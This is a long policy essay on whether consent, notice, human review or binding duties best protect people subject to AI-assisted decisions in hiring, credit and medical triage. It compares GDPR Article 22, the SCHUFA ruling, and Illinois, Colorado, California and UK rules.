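Ploug and Holm doubt that a right to refuse protects patients well. A patient who refuses avoids a tool's mistakes but does nothing to correct them, and she loses whatever benefit the tool offers. As tools improve, more people will give up the right to refuse so they can get that benefit, much as people click "agree" to reach a website. Ploug and Holm propose an additional right to an independent second opinion, which would let Petra keep the AI reading and have someone check it. Ploug still supports a right to refuse. A commentary he led, described in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, calls for rights both to withdraw consent and to seek a second opinion.

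Ploug and Holm think the second opinion could come from another AI system instead of a human, as long as its model is substantially independent of the first system's. This would reduce the burden on doctors. It might also be quick enough for urgent cases, in which patients can rarely get a second opinion now.

But two systems from different companies may not be as independent as they look. If both learned from scans in which a certain kind of nodule was rare, both could miss it, and their agreement would give Petra false confidence. If they disagreed, someone would still have to decide which was right. A second AI opinion also does nothing for a patient who objects to AI itself. It is best seen as a way to catch errors, and patients who want a human to make the judgement should still be able to refuse AI.

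### How many people would ask for a human?

Little is known about how often people use a human alternative when an organisation offers one. Temsah and colleagues say researchers still need to study how many patients wish to decline language models and whether those patients fare differently. The 22% who asked for a human interviewer in the Philippines were choosing who would interview them, not who would make the decision.

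Low use of a human alternative would be hard to interpret in any case. Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, interviewed 21 patients at a hospital in Basel, most of whom saw AI as unavoidable progress. One said that "we have no other choice left", because there would soon be too few doctors. Another wondered whether patients had any right to a say in the introduction of AI. People who think like this are unlikely to ask for a human, even if they would prefer one. Others in the study wouldn't ask because they were happy to let their doctor decide.

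People who go ahead and apply may have doubts too. On a five-point scale, the job seekers in the conjoint experiment rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI at 3.24 on average, but their belief that employers have the right to use it this way at 2.85. About 8% intended to apply even though they rejected that right.

An organisation that offers a human route should therefore record more than the number of people who take it. It could track how long they wait, compare their results with everyone else's, and ask a sample of people who didn't take the route whether they knew about it and would have preferred it. If 200 of the 1,000 borrowers at Ben's lender would have preferred a loan officer but only three asked for one, the lender needs to find out what stopped the rest.

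## What happens when the law requires consent?

Anna's employer and Ben's lender chose whether to ask for agreement to an AI assessment, but some laws require organisations to get it. An organisation in the European Union may need a person's explicit consent before it lets software alone make an important decision about her, and an employer in Illinois must get an applicant's agreement before using AI to evaluate a recorded interview. How well these rules protect an applicant depends largely on what happens if she refuses.

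### Europe's ban and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. The United Kingdom inherited it but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions, so suppose here that Anna, Ben and Petra live in an EU country.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. Sønderborg and Bredkjær (2026), in *Den registreredes rettigheder ved fuldautomatiserede afgørelser efter GDPR artikel 22*, a Danish law thesis, set out three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if:

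- the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards
- the person gives explicit consent.

Explicit consent is agreement given by an express statement, such as a signature under "I agree that software may decide whether I get an interview". Neither Anna's tick-box nor Ben's loan terms included such a statement.

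One alternative to asking for consent is to have a person make the decision, but that person has to do more than approve the software's output. According to ZwillGen's *Where AI & Privacy Intersect* (2026), a reviewer who never departs from the system's recommendation may look like a rubber stamp. Anna's recruiter only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them, so Article 22 would probably still apply to Anna's rejection.

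The organisation can also rely on the contract exception. Guidance from European data protection regulators describes a business with tens of thousands of applications, which may need software to produce a shortlist because its staff can't read them all. But under the guidance, automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work. Interviewing 10,000 applicants for half an hour each would take recruiters 5,000 hours. With 1,000 applicants it would take 500 hours, and Anna's employer would have a much weaker case for relying on the exception.

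If Anna did consent to let the software decide, she would keep some protection. Under both the consent and contract exceptions, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Sønderborg and Bredkjær point out that people can use these rights effectively only if they get relevant information.

### A stricter rule for health data

An organisation needs explicit consent, or a law that permits the decision for reasons of substantial public interest, to base a solely automated decision on sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin or religion. This applies even when the contract exception would otherwise cover the decision.

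Petra's diagnosis falls outside this rule because a radiologist makes it. Under the GDPR, hospitals can also use health data for ordinary diagnosis and treatment without relying on consent. Her urgency score is harder to classify. Under the regulators' guidance, decisions that affect access to health services can be significant, so the hospital might need her explicit consent if the score alone could delay her scan by weeks.

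Consent isn't a good solution for a queue that patients share. A better one would be for a clinician to check the queue and move patients whose scores look wrong. That would take the decision outside Article 22 if the checks were genuine, and it would protect patients who never read the consent form.

### When consent is free enough

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A person must be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as she gave it, although withdrawing doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

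If an organisation makes a contract or service conditional on consent to data processing that the contract doesn't require, this counts heavily against treating the consent as free under Article 7(4). Recital 43, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, adds that consent is doubtful where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation. Under recital 42, consent isn't free if the person can't refuse or withdraw it "without detriment".

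These conditions make it hard for Anna's employer to rely on consent. Suppose the employer drops everyone who refuses the software. If the software is necessary for choosing whom to hire, the employer can use the contract exception and doesn't need consent. If it isn't necessary, dropping them is strong evidence that the applicants who agreed had no free choice. Consent is therefore useful mainly to an employer that has another way to consider applicants who refuse.

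The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about Facebook in 2023. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, it held that users must be able to keep using the service if they refuse data processing that isn't necessary for it. Meta had to offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The court did not say how high the fee could be. A £150 charge for a loan officer's time might be appropriate for some borrowers but make refusal impossible for Ben.

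The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, is especially doubtful about employers. Its 2020 guidelines on consent describe it as problematic for them to rely on the consent of "current or future employees", because people may fear the consequences of refusing. The EDPB allows exceptions when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere during filming. Anna would need something comparable, such as an interview with a recruiter who doesn't know that she turned down the software.

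When a regulator rejects an employer's reliance on consent, workers don't necessarily gain a veto. In 2019 the Greek regulator fined PwC Business Solutions €150,000 for using consent as its legal ground for processing employees' data. It found that the company had given employees the false impression that the processing depended on their agreement, when the company relied on other grounds. The ruling made the company be more honest with employees about this, but the company could continue any processing for which it had another valid legal ground.

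### When a credit score is the decision

Many lenders buy a credit score from an outside agency instead of calculating their own. Before December 2023, an agency could argue that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. But the lender often couldn't explain how the agency had calculated the score.

A German woman's loan application failed after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete anything that was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described in general terms how it calculated scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. She complained to the regional data protection regulator and, after it declined to act, went to court.

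In case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, borrowers couldn't get the information that the credit agency refused to provide, because the bank couldn't supply it.

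ZwillGen describes the test as whether the score played "a determining role", which leaves some room for argument. After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers regarded its scores as important but not usually decisive on their own. That doesn't settle whether the test is met, because a lender can draw strongly on a score and still consider other information. A court could test this by comparing what happened to borrowers with similar incomes and debts but different scores. If the lender accepted 90% of those just above a certain score and 5% of those just below it, the score would be deciding most of the cases near that line.

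Ben's lender runs its own model, so the ruling doesn't change much for him. If the lender had instead bought his medium risk band from an agency and priced the loan mainly on that, Ben could demand an explanation from the agency as well as the lender. The agency would have to justify its automated decision under Article 22, and if it relied on consent or a contract, it would have to let him contest the score. He could show the agency the invoice for the deleted payment, and a correction might help him with every lender that uses its scores.

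The ruling might also lead to more consent forms. An agency often has no contract with the borrower. The German court seriously doubted that the national law on credit scoring was compatible with EU law, and the Court of Justice left that question for it to settle. An agency that qualified for no other exception would need the borrower's explicit consent, which lenders could collect for it on their application forms. If nearly every lender used the same agency, a borrower who refused to sign might not find another lender.

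The Court was ruling on credit scores, but its reasoning could apply to Anna. The partner firm gives her a red rating, and the employer relies heavily on it when rejecting her. If a court applied the same test to hiring, the partner firm couldn't avoid Article 22 by saying it only supplies ratings.

### A proposal to need consent less often

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The change would let an organisation use the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Anna's employer would no longer have to show that its recruiters couldn't handle the applications, so it would have little reason to ask for her consent. The Commission presented the change as a clarification. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from AK Europa, the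 Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a move away from the general ban.

Member states have been less enthusiastic about changing Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, because it appeared to drop the changes to the article. A later draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), reworded the article again in May. It restored the right not to be subject to automated decisions and kept the existing safeguards, but its recital still appeared to allow automation where a human could make the decision. In June, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) did not include Article 22 in its list of ways the compromise would simplify the GDPR.

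EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, summarises its provisions on personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention any change to automated decisions. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, which is due in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree on a law, and the Commission's wording could return during the negotiations.

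The October position would also affect data consent. Rudl explains that companies could train AI on personal data if they had a "legitimate interest" in doing so, and that people would have a right to object. The partner firm might then be able to train its next model on Anna's recording unless she objected. In noyb's *AI*, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls the plan "a digital expropriation of Europeans". That may overstate how automatic the permission would be, but someone can hardly object to the use of her recording if she never learns that a firm has it.

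The EU may also weaken the rights people have after a decision is made. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the Commission's proposals would weaken data protection rights for all workers in the EU. One of these is the right to request one's own data, which Uber drivers have used to defend their rights. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. Under the Council of the EU's May draft, organisations would have to show that the person had an abusive intention to refuse a request.

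### Illinois and Maryland

The Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force in Illinois since January 2020, requires something very close to decision consent. It applies when an employer asks applicants for a job in the state to record video interviews and uses AI to analyse the recordings. Before the interview, the employer must tell each applicant that it may use AI, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and get her consent to that evaluation. It may not use AI to evaluate anyone who hasn't consented.

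In Illinois, Anna would therefore have received a better email. But the Act doesn't require the employer to offer her another kind of interview if she refuses, or expressly require it to tell her what a red score would lead to. If she asks, the employer must delete her video within 30 days and instruct anyone else who has a copy to do the same, but it has no stated duty to reconsider her without the score. An employer might dispute whether the Act covers software that reads only a transcript, because the Act doesn't define AI. The Act also specifies no penalty and gives applicants no express right to sue.

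A 2022 amendment added a duty that doesn't depend on consent. Employers that rely solely on AI analysis to choose candidates for in-person interviews must report the race and ethnicity of applicants who are chosen, those who aren't, and those who are hired. The state must then check the data for signs of racial bias. This could reveal a pattern that no applicant could see when deciding whether to consent.

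Illinois also has an older and much more powerful law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of their face geometry, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without proving any other harm.

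This is a form of data consent, so it would help Anna only if the software scanned her face or made a voiceprint, and scoring a transcript requires neither. The Act also exempts many financial institutions and excludes medical images such as X-rays and CT scans, so it would probably do little for Ben and Petra. Employers can insist on consent, because the Act's definition of a written release includes one that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". European regulators doubt consent given under such a condition.

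Maryland has had a narrower law since October 2020. An employer may not use facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. The waiver must state her name, the date of the interview, that she consents to facial recognition and whether she read the waiver. The employer doesn't have to explain what it will do with the template, and an applicant's statement that she read the waiver is weak evidence that she understood it.

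Applying the five tests for a genuine yes shows how much the laws differ.

| | GDPR explicit consent | Illinois video interviews | Illinois biometrics | Maryland face templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told | use, logic and likely consequences | use, how it works and types of characteristics | what, why and for how long | only that the employer uses facial recognition |
| Understood what mattered | clear information required, but no test | no test | no test | form records whether she read it |
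| Acceptable alternative | usually needed for consent to be free | not required | not required | not required |
| No penalty | required | not stated | employer can make signing a condition of the job | not stated |
| Could withdraw | yes, but earlier processing stays lawful | can have the video deleted | no general right, but the company must eventually delete the data | not stated |

### Did employers change what they do?

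There is little evidence on what happens when the law requires consent, especially for the two interview laws. HireVue, a large supplier of video interview software, announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its new assessments. The Illinois and Maryland laws had taken effect the year before, but HireVue was also facing public criticism and a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission from the privacy group EPIC, so the timing alone can't show that the laws caused the change.

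The Biometric Information Privacy Act has changed some companies' behaviour. Sony, for example, doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois, because the dog recognises faces. The threat of lawsuits probably explains this better than the consent rule. In 2022 a jury found that the railway company BNSF had violated the Act 45,600 times by scanning truck drivers' fingerprints without written releases. At $5,000 each, that came to $228 million. The judge later set the damages aside, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

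BNSF could have avoided the case by having every driver sign a consent form, even if the drivers had needed to sign to do their jobs. Heavy penalties therefore make companies take a consent rule seriously, but if the rule requires only a signature, they will just collect signatures.

In Europe, the stricter conditions have not kept AI out of staffing decisions. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that 42% of surveyed EU employers use AI for these decisions, although nearly half of those surveyed distrust it. Many of these uses presumably leave a human in charge, and the survey figures don't include how many employers asked for consent, so we can't tell from them whether Article 22 works. Judging by these figures, though, most of the people affected will probably need protection that doesn't depend on Article 22 consent.

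### A veto or a signature

The best argument for requiring consent is that it gives an applicant some power before the decision, when an explanation can still change what she does. An employer that has to describe its software to every applicant must first find out what the software does. It also risks losing applicants if the description is alarming. Even Illinois's weak video law would have required the employer to tell Anna what she was agreeing to, and she could have declined.

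Such a veto is weak if applicants who use it lose the chance of a job. If 1,000 applicants in Illinois behaved like those in the Philippine hiring experiment, about 220 would prefer a recruiter but only about 50 would refuse to sign. About 170 of the 950 who signed would therefore have preferred a recruiter, and the employer could not tell which ones they were.

Those signatures could leave the 170 worse off than if nobody had asked for them. The employer could answer complaints by saying that the applicants had agreed, when it would otherwise have to show that the software was accurate and fair. Spector-Bagdady and London make much the same objection to hospitals that ask patients to accept an unproven tool. European law limits the problem by preserving people's right to contest a decision after they consent. In Illinois, consent doesn't excuse an employer from discrimination law, but the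 video law gives applicants no right of appeal.

Aloisi and De Stefano want unions to bargain over how employers introduce and design these systems, because telling workers shortly before installation gives them no real influence. A union can reject a tool without any individual worker seeming difficult, and fear of seeming difficult is one of the main reasons people hesitate to refuse. But Anna doesn't work for the insurance company yet, and its staff may care more about how software sets their shifts than about how it screens applicants.

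Illinois could strengthen its video interview law by requiring employers to consider applicants who refuse AI on the same terms as those who accept it. Some employers would then offer review by a recruiter, and others might stop using the software because running both processes cost too much. Either result would help Anna more than a longer consent form would, though the second would also take the software away from applicants who preferred it.

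## What do newer laws use in place of consent?

Most newer laws on decisions made with AI let Anna's employer use the software without asking for her consent, but require the employer to tell her about it and, in most cases, to have a person review a rejection if she challenges it. A few laws also set standards for the software itself, which protect her even if she never reads a notice.

### Colorado's notice, correction and review

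Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The law firm Davis Polk says the replacement drops the original duty of reasonable care and the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

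The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software "materially influences" a decision about a job, a loan, housing, education, insurance, healthcare or public services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A human can make the final decision and the law may still apply, so it covers many AI-assisted decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. The organisation has three main duties:

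1. **Before using the software**, it must give clear notice that it uses such software and explain how to find out more. A prominent link near the application form is enough.
2. **Within 30 days of an adverse decision**, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to ask for the software's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data used.
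3. **If the person asks**, it must tell her how to correct inaccurate data and give her an opportunity for meaningful human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

These duties apply whether or not the person agreed to the software. But the law gives people no right to refuse it, so after reading the notice Anna can only continue or withdraw. Job applicants still gain something, because Colorado's general privacy law excludes them, as the National Law Review points out.

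For human review to count as meaningful under the law, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to review it, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and must not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also know what the software is for, its main limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output. For Anna, the primary evidence would presumably include her recording, and a reviewer who saw only a red score on the dashboard would not meet these requirements.

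The right to correct data covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. Anna could correct a transcript that misreported her answers, but not the red rating. Ben could argue that the lender made his data materially inaccurate by deleting the payment, and then ask someone to price the loan again.

But Ben might not get that far, because worse terms count as an adverse outcome only if they are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny someone's access to a loan, or otherwise fundamentally alter it. The lender could reply that Ben got his £6,000. His loan is also for a business, and the attorney general's rules refer to "consumer" lending, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Those rules also cover debt collection and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

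Petra would get even less, because the law exempts most healthcare providers, except when they make employment decisions. It also exempts medical devices that the federal drug regulator oversees. Her hospital would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses "advanced technologies", which it could include with its other notices.

### When the recruiter has seen the score

New York's law lets employers judge how much a score counted. Rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 make it harder for employers there to conclude that a score counted for little. The rules, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), presume that a score, rank, classification or recommendation that software produces about a person materially influenced the result if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision.

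The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who made the decision had independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output, with enough time, authority and expertise to do so. It also helps to show that the employer has made a decision that went against the software.

The rules include a hiring example in which a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer can't rebut it. Anna's employer couldn't either, because its recruiter only glances at the candidates marked red.

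An employer might try to avoid the presumption by hiding the scores from its recruiters. That could be a real improvement if the recruiters judged every applicant themselves. But if the software also chose which applicants the recruiters saw, it would still affect the outcome, and the law would still apply.

Employers have to give notice before using the software, when they can't yet know whether each manager will do enough to rebut the presumption, so a cautious employer will notify everyone. The presumption determines only whether the law applies, not whether the employer discriminated or chose badly.

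Once the law does apply, the rules give an employer 15 days to answer a request for more information, according to Staney. The employer must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer. Staney adds that the rules are not yet final, and that a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules in xAI's case.

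The explanation may still give Anna too little information to support a challenge. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules by graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision before they can dispute it. The statute requires the employer to describe the software's role and, on request, the types of data it used. An employer could do both without telling Anna which of her five answers scored badly. American lenders already have to be more specific when they refuse credit.

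### The United Kingdom's narrower ban

The United Kingdom has gone further than Colorado in removing consent. It used to restrict solely automated decisions as the EU does, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps those restrictions only for decisions based on sensitive data. For decisions based on other data, an employer can rely on its "legitimate interests" unless the applicant's interests and rights outweigh them.

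In exchange, the employer must tell the applicant about the decision and give her much the same safeguards that Article 22 requires when a decision is based on consent, including human intervention. Anna keeps these safeguards without signing anything, and the employer can't answer her complaint by producing a signed consent form.

Under UK data protection law, she can also object if the employer relies on its legitimate interests to use her data. The employer must then stop using her data in that way unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This is weaker than an opt-out because the employer first judges whether its own grounds are compelling.

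Ben's sensitive data could be hard to separate from his ordinary data. A year of bank transactions might include payments to a clinic, a trade union or a mosque. If the lender based its decision partly on such information, it might need his explicit consent after all. It could instead remove those payments before running the model, which would probably protect him better than asking him to tick another box.

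All of this applies only to decisions with no meaningful human involvement, so the ICO's test for such involvement helps determine which decisions are covered. The British guidance sets out what counts as involvement for employers. Colorado's presumption addresses the same problem by requiring employers to produce evidence of involvement once a recruiter has seen a score.

### California's opt-out

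California's rules on automated decision-making also take effect on 1 January 2027, and they come closest to giving people a choice. They apply mainly to larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal data. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules cover only software that makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

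An earlier draft was broader. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* describes complaints that it could have covered spreadsheets, calculators and tools that only assist a human. The narrower version avoids that, but it leaves out many decisions in which a recruiter reads the file but still gives the score too much weight.

California's advance notice would be much more useful to Anna than Colorado's because it covers most of what she would need to know to make a choice. A company must tell people which kinds of personal data affect the output, how it uses the output and what part a human plays. It must also explain how to opt out, how it will make decisions about people who opt out, and that it may not retaliate against them.

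But companies can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. In hiring, they don't have to offer either if they use the software only to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. So Anna might read a careful description of the software and still have no way to opt out or appeal.

This exception is defensible because an employer whose software works and doesn't discriminate has met the most important condition for using it, and running a second process for thousands of applicants would be expensive. But the employer will usually be the first to judge whether its software works. Wang and colleagues also found that job seekers valued appeals just as much when a system made few errors as when it made many, so accurate software doesn't necessarily remove the demand for them.

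Ben would have a different problem in California, where the rules cover the "provision or denial" of a loan. A lender could argue that they don't cover the interest rate it charges someone it accepts.

The table shows what Anna could expect in each place, assuming that the law covers her employer and that it uses no sensitive data.

| | Colorado | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | software materially influences the result | no real human involvement | no meaningful human involvement |
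| Before the decision | general notice | detailed notice | information about the use of her data |
| Refusing the software | no right | opt-out, unless the employer offers an appeal or the hiring exception applies | can object, but the employer may have compelling grounds to continue |
| After a rejection | account of the software's role, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable | access to information about the output, and sometimes an appeal | information, human intervention and a right to contest |

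### Standards for the software itself

All the rights in the last row of the table apply after a person has lost something. The European Union's AI Act, which is separate from the GDPR, imposes duties much earlier. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing a person's creditworthiness. AI in medical devices can also be high-risk, and the tool that marked Petra's scan probably would be.

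The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, and test that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and are aware of automation bias. The employer or lender that uses the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system's performance and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can generally ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

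These duties would do more for Anna than a consent form, since she can't inspect the training data. But the EU has postponed the duties for hiring and credit systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. Colorado has dropped comparable duties. Its law does stop employers and developers from using contracts to shift liability for their own discrimination to each other, but someone still has to find the discrimination and bring a case.

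Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The ban has no exception for consent, so an employer can't score how enthusiastic Anna looks on video even if she signs a form allowing it.

The basic idea of California's SB 947 is that an employer should not rely solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Consent would be a particularly poor safeguard here, because an employee who refused to let software judge her conduct would be arguing with the people who could fire her.

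Other laws give workers a collective right to information. Since 2021, employers in Spain have had to tell works councils about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or decisions about who gets and keeps a job. Spain addressed collective information rights again in Royal Decree 723/2026. A works council can compare many cases and hire an expert, which no single applicant could do. The right to information doesn't let the council veto an algorithm, so a council that objects still has to negotiate.

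### The case for duties

Consent protects a person only if she can understand what she is agreeing to and can refuse without losing something she needs. Anna can do neither very well. A duty to test the software or have a competent person watch her recording applies regardless of how much she understands or how badly she needs the job. Similarly, people who eat in restaurants rely on hygiene rules rather than inspecting the kitchen themselves.

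Duties can also deal with problems that one person's consent can't settle, such as unravelling among borrowers or the fairness of a patient queue.

The argument is most convincing where nearly everyone wants the same thing. No applicant benefits from a faulty transcript, and no honest borrower wants a lender to delete her income, so there is little to gain by asking people whether they want these errors corrected. The argument is less convincing where people disagree, such as about whether a person or a program should judge an interview.

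### People who would choose differently

A fixed rule can override people who would have accepted what it forbids. This was Solove's worry about banning harmful uses of data, and it applies to some of these duties more than others. A duty to give notice or correct data takes no options away from Anna, but the European ban on inferring emotions removes one. Some applicants might believe that such software would show them at their best.

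Colorado's rule that AI may not assist a reviewer is a less obvious example. Most people who ask for a human review probably want a human's own judgement. But someone who thinks recruiters are biased might prefer a second, independent AI system, as Ploug and Holm suggest for patients, or a recruiter who uses AI to check for inconsistencies. The rule protects her from a reviewer who repeats the machine's answer, but it also denies her a kind of review she might have trusted more.

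Duties also cost money, and applicants may bear some of that cost. If every rejection could lead to a human review, an employer might interview fewer people or stop using software that some applicants preferred. A borrower might pay slightly more for her loan so that others can have theirs reconsidered. These drawbacks are a reason to choose duties carefully, but a weaker reason to return to consent, because Anna must currently choose between the software and no job, and removing the duties would not give her a better choice.

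A law could often impose a duty and still leave people a choice. For example, it could require every employer to test its software and then let applicants choose between the software and a recruiter. California's opt-out comes fairly close to this where no exception applies.

### Rights that someone has to use

A right to review helps only those who use it. In the earlier example, software wrongly rejected 20 of every 100 qualified applicants, and appeals reversed only two or three of those rejections. If the law instead required testing that cut wrongful rejections from 20 to 15, it would help five people, even if they didn't know the law existed. If reviews corrected half of the errors they examined, 10 of the 20 rejected applicants would have to request one for reviews to help as many people.

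To use her rights in Colorado, Anna would have to open the disclosure, suspect a mistake, and believe that asking was worth the trouble. The employer could then decline to review the decision if a review wasn't commercially reasonable. A review is probably least reasonable when there are thousands of applicants, which is also when employers rely most on software.

Delay is another obstacle. If the disclosure arrived on the thirtieth day and Anna asked for a review at once, the employer could take another 45 days, so she might wait two and a half months for an answer. The statute doesn't require the employer to keep a place open for her, so the trainee post may have gone to someone else by then. Correcting Ben's interest rate after the same wait would still save him money for the rest of the loan.

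Review rights can still help people who never use them. An employer that expects some applicants to ask for a review has a reason to keep better records and check its software beforehand. How strong that reason is depends on how many applicants ask and what happens to employers that ignore their requests.

### Regulators with other things to do

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law, and applicants can't sue under it. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement it in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, or one person working two days a week. The law covers employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and schools across the state. The attorney general has other consumer protection staff, but New York's experience suggests that a regulator with few resources will miss a lot.

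The attorney general must generally give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation can't be corrected or the organisation broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This is sensible for an employer that made an honest mistake in its first notice. But an employer that didn't know it was breaking the law could also do nothing until it was warned, and pay no penalty for the applicants it had already rejected.

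The attorney general has also said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general and leaves the key words undefined. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months after the final rules before the duties take effect. Consumer groups including EPIC wanted stronger rules. The vagueness should also worry applicants, because the carelessness of a recruiter who glances at red scores may be neither egregious nor intentional.

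From January 2028 until the start of 2030, the attorney general must report each year how many cases were brought and how many organisations were given time to correct a violation. The statute doesn't require the reports to include how many people asked for a human review, how many were turned down or how many decisions changed. Without those figures, a low number of cases could mean either that employers were complying or that nobody was checking.

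Weak enforcement can undermine consent laws too, and strong enforcement helps only if it penalizes the right failure. The penalties in Illinois's biometric law gave companies a reason to collect signatures. If employers faced the same penalties for not doing a real review, they would have a reason to watch Anna's recording. Some might also stop using the software, or settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial.
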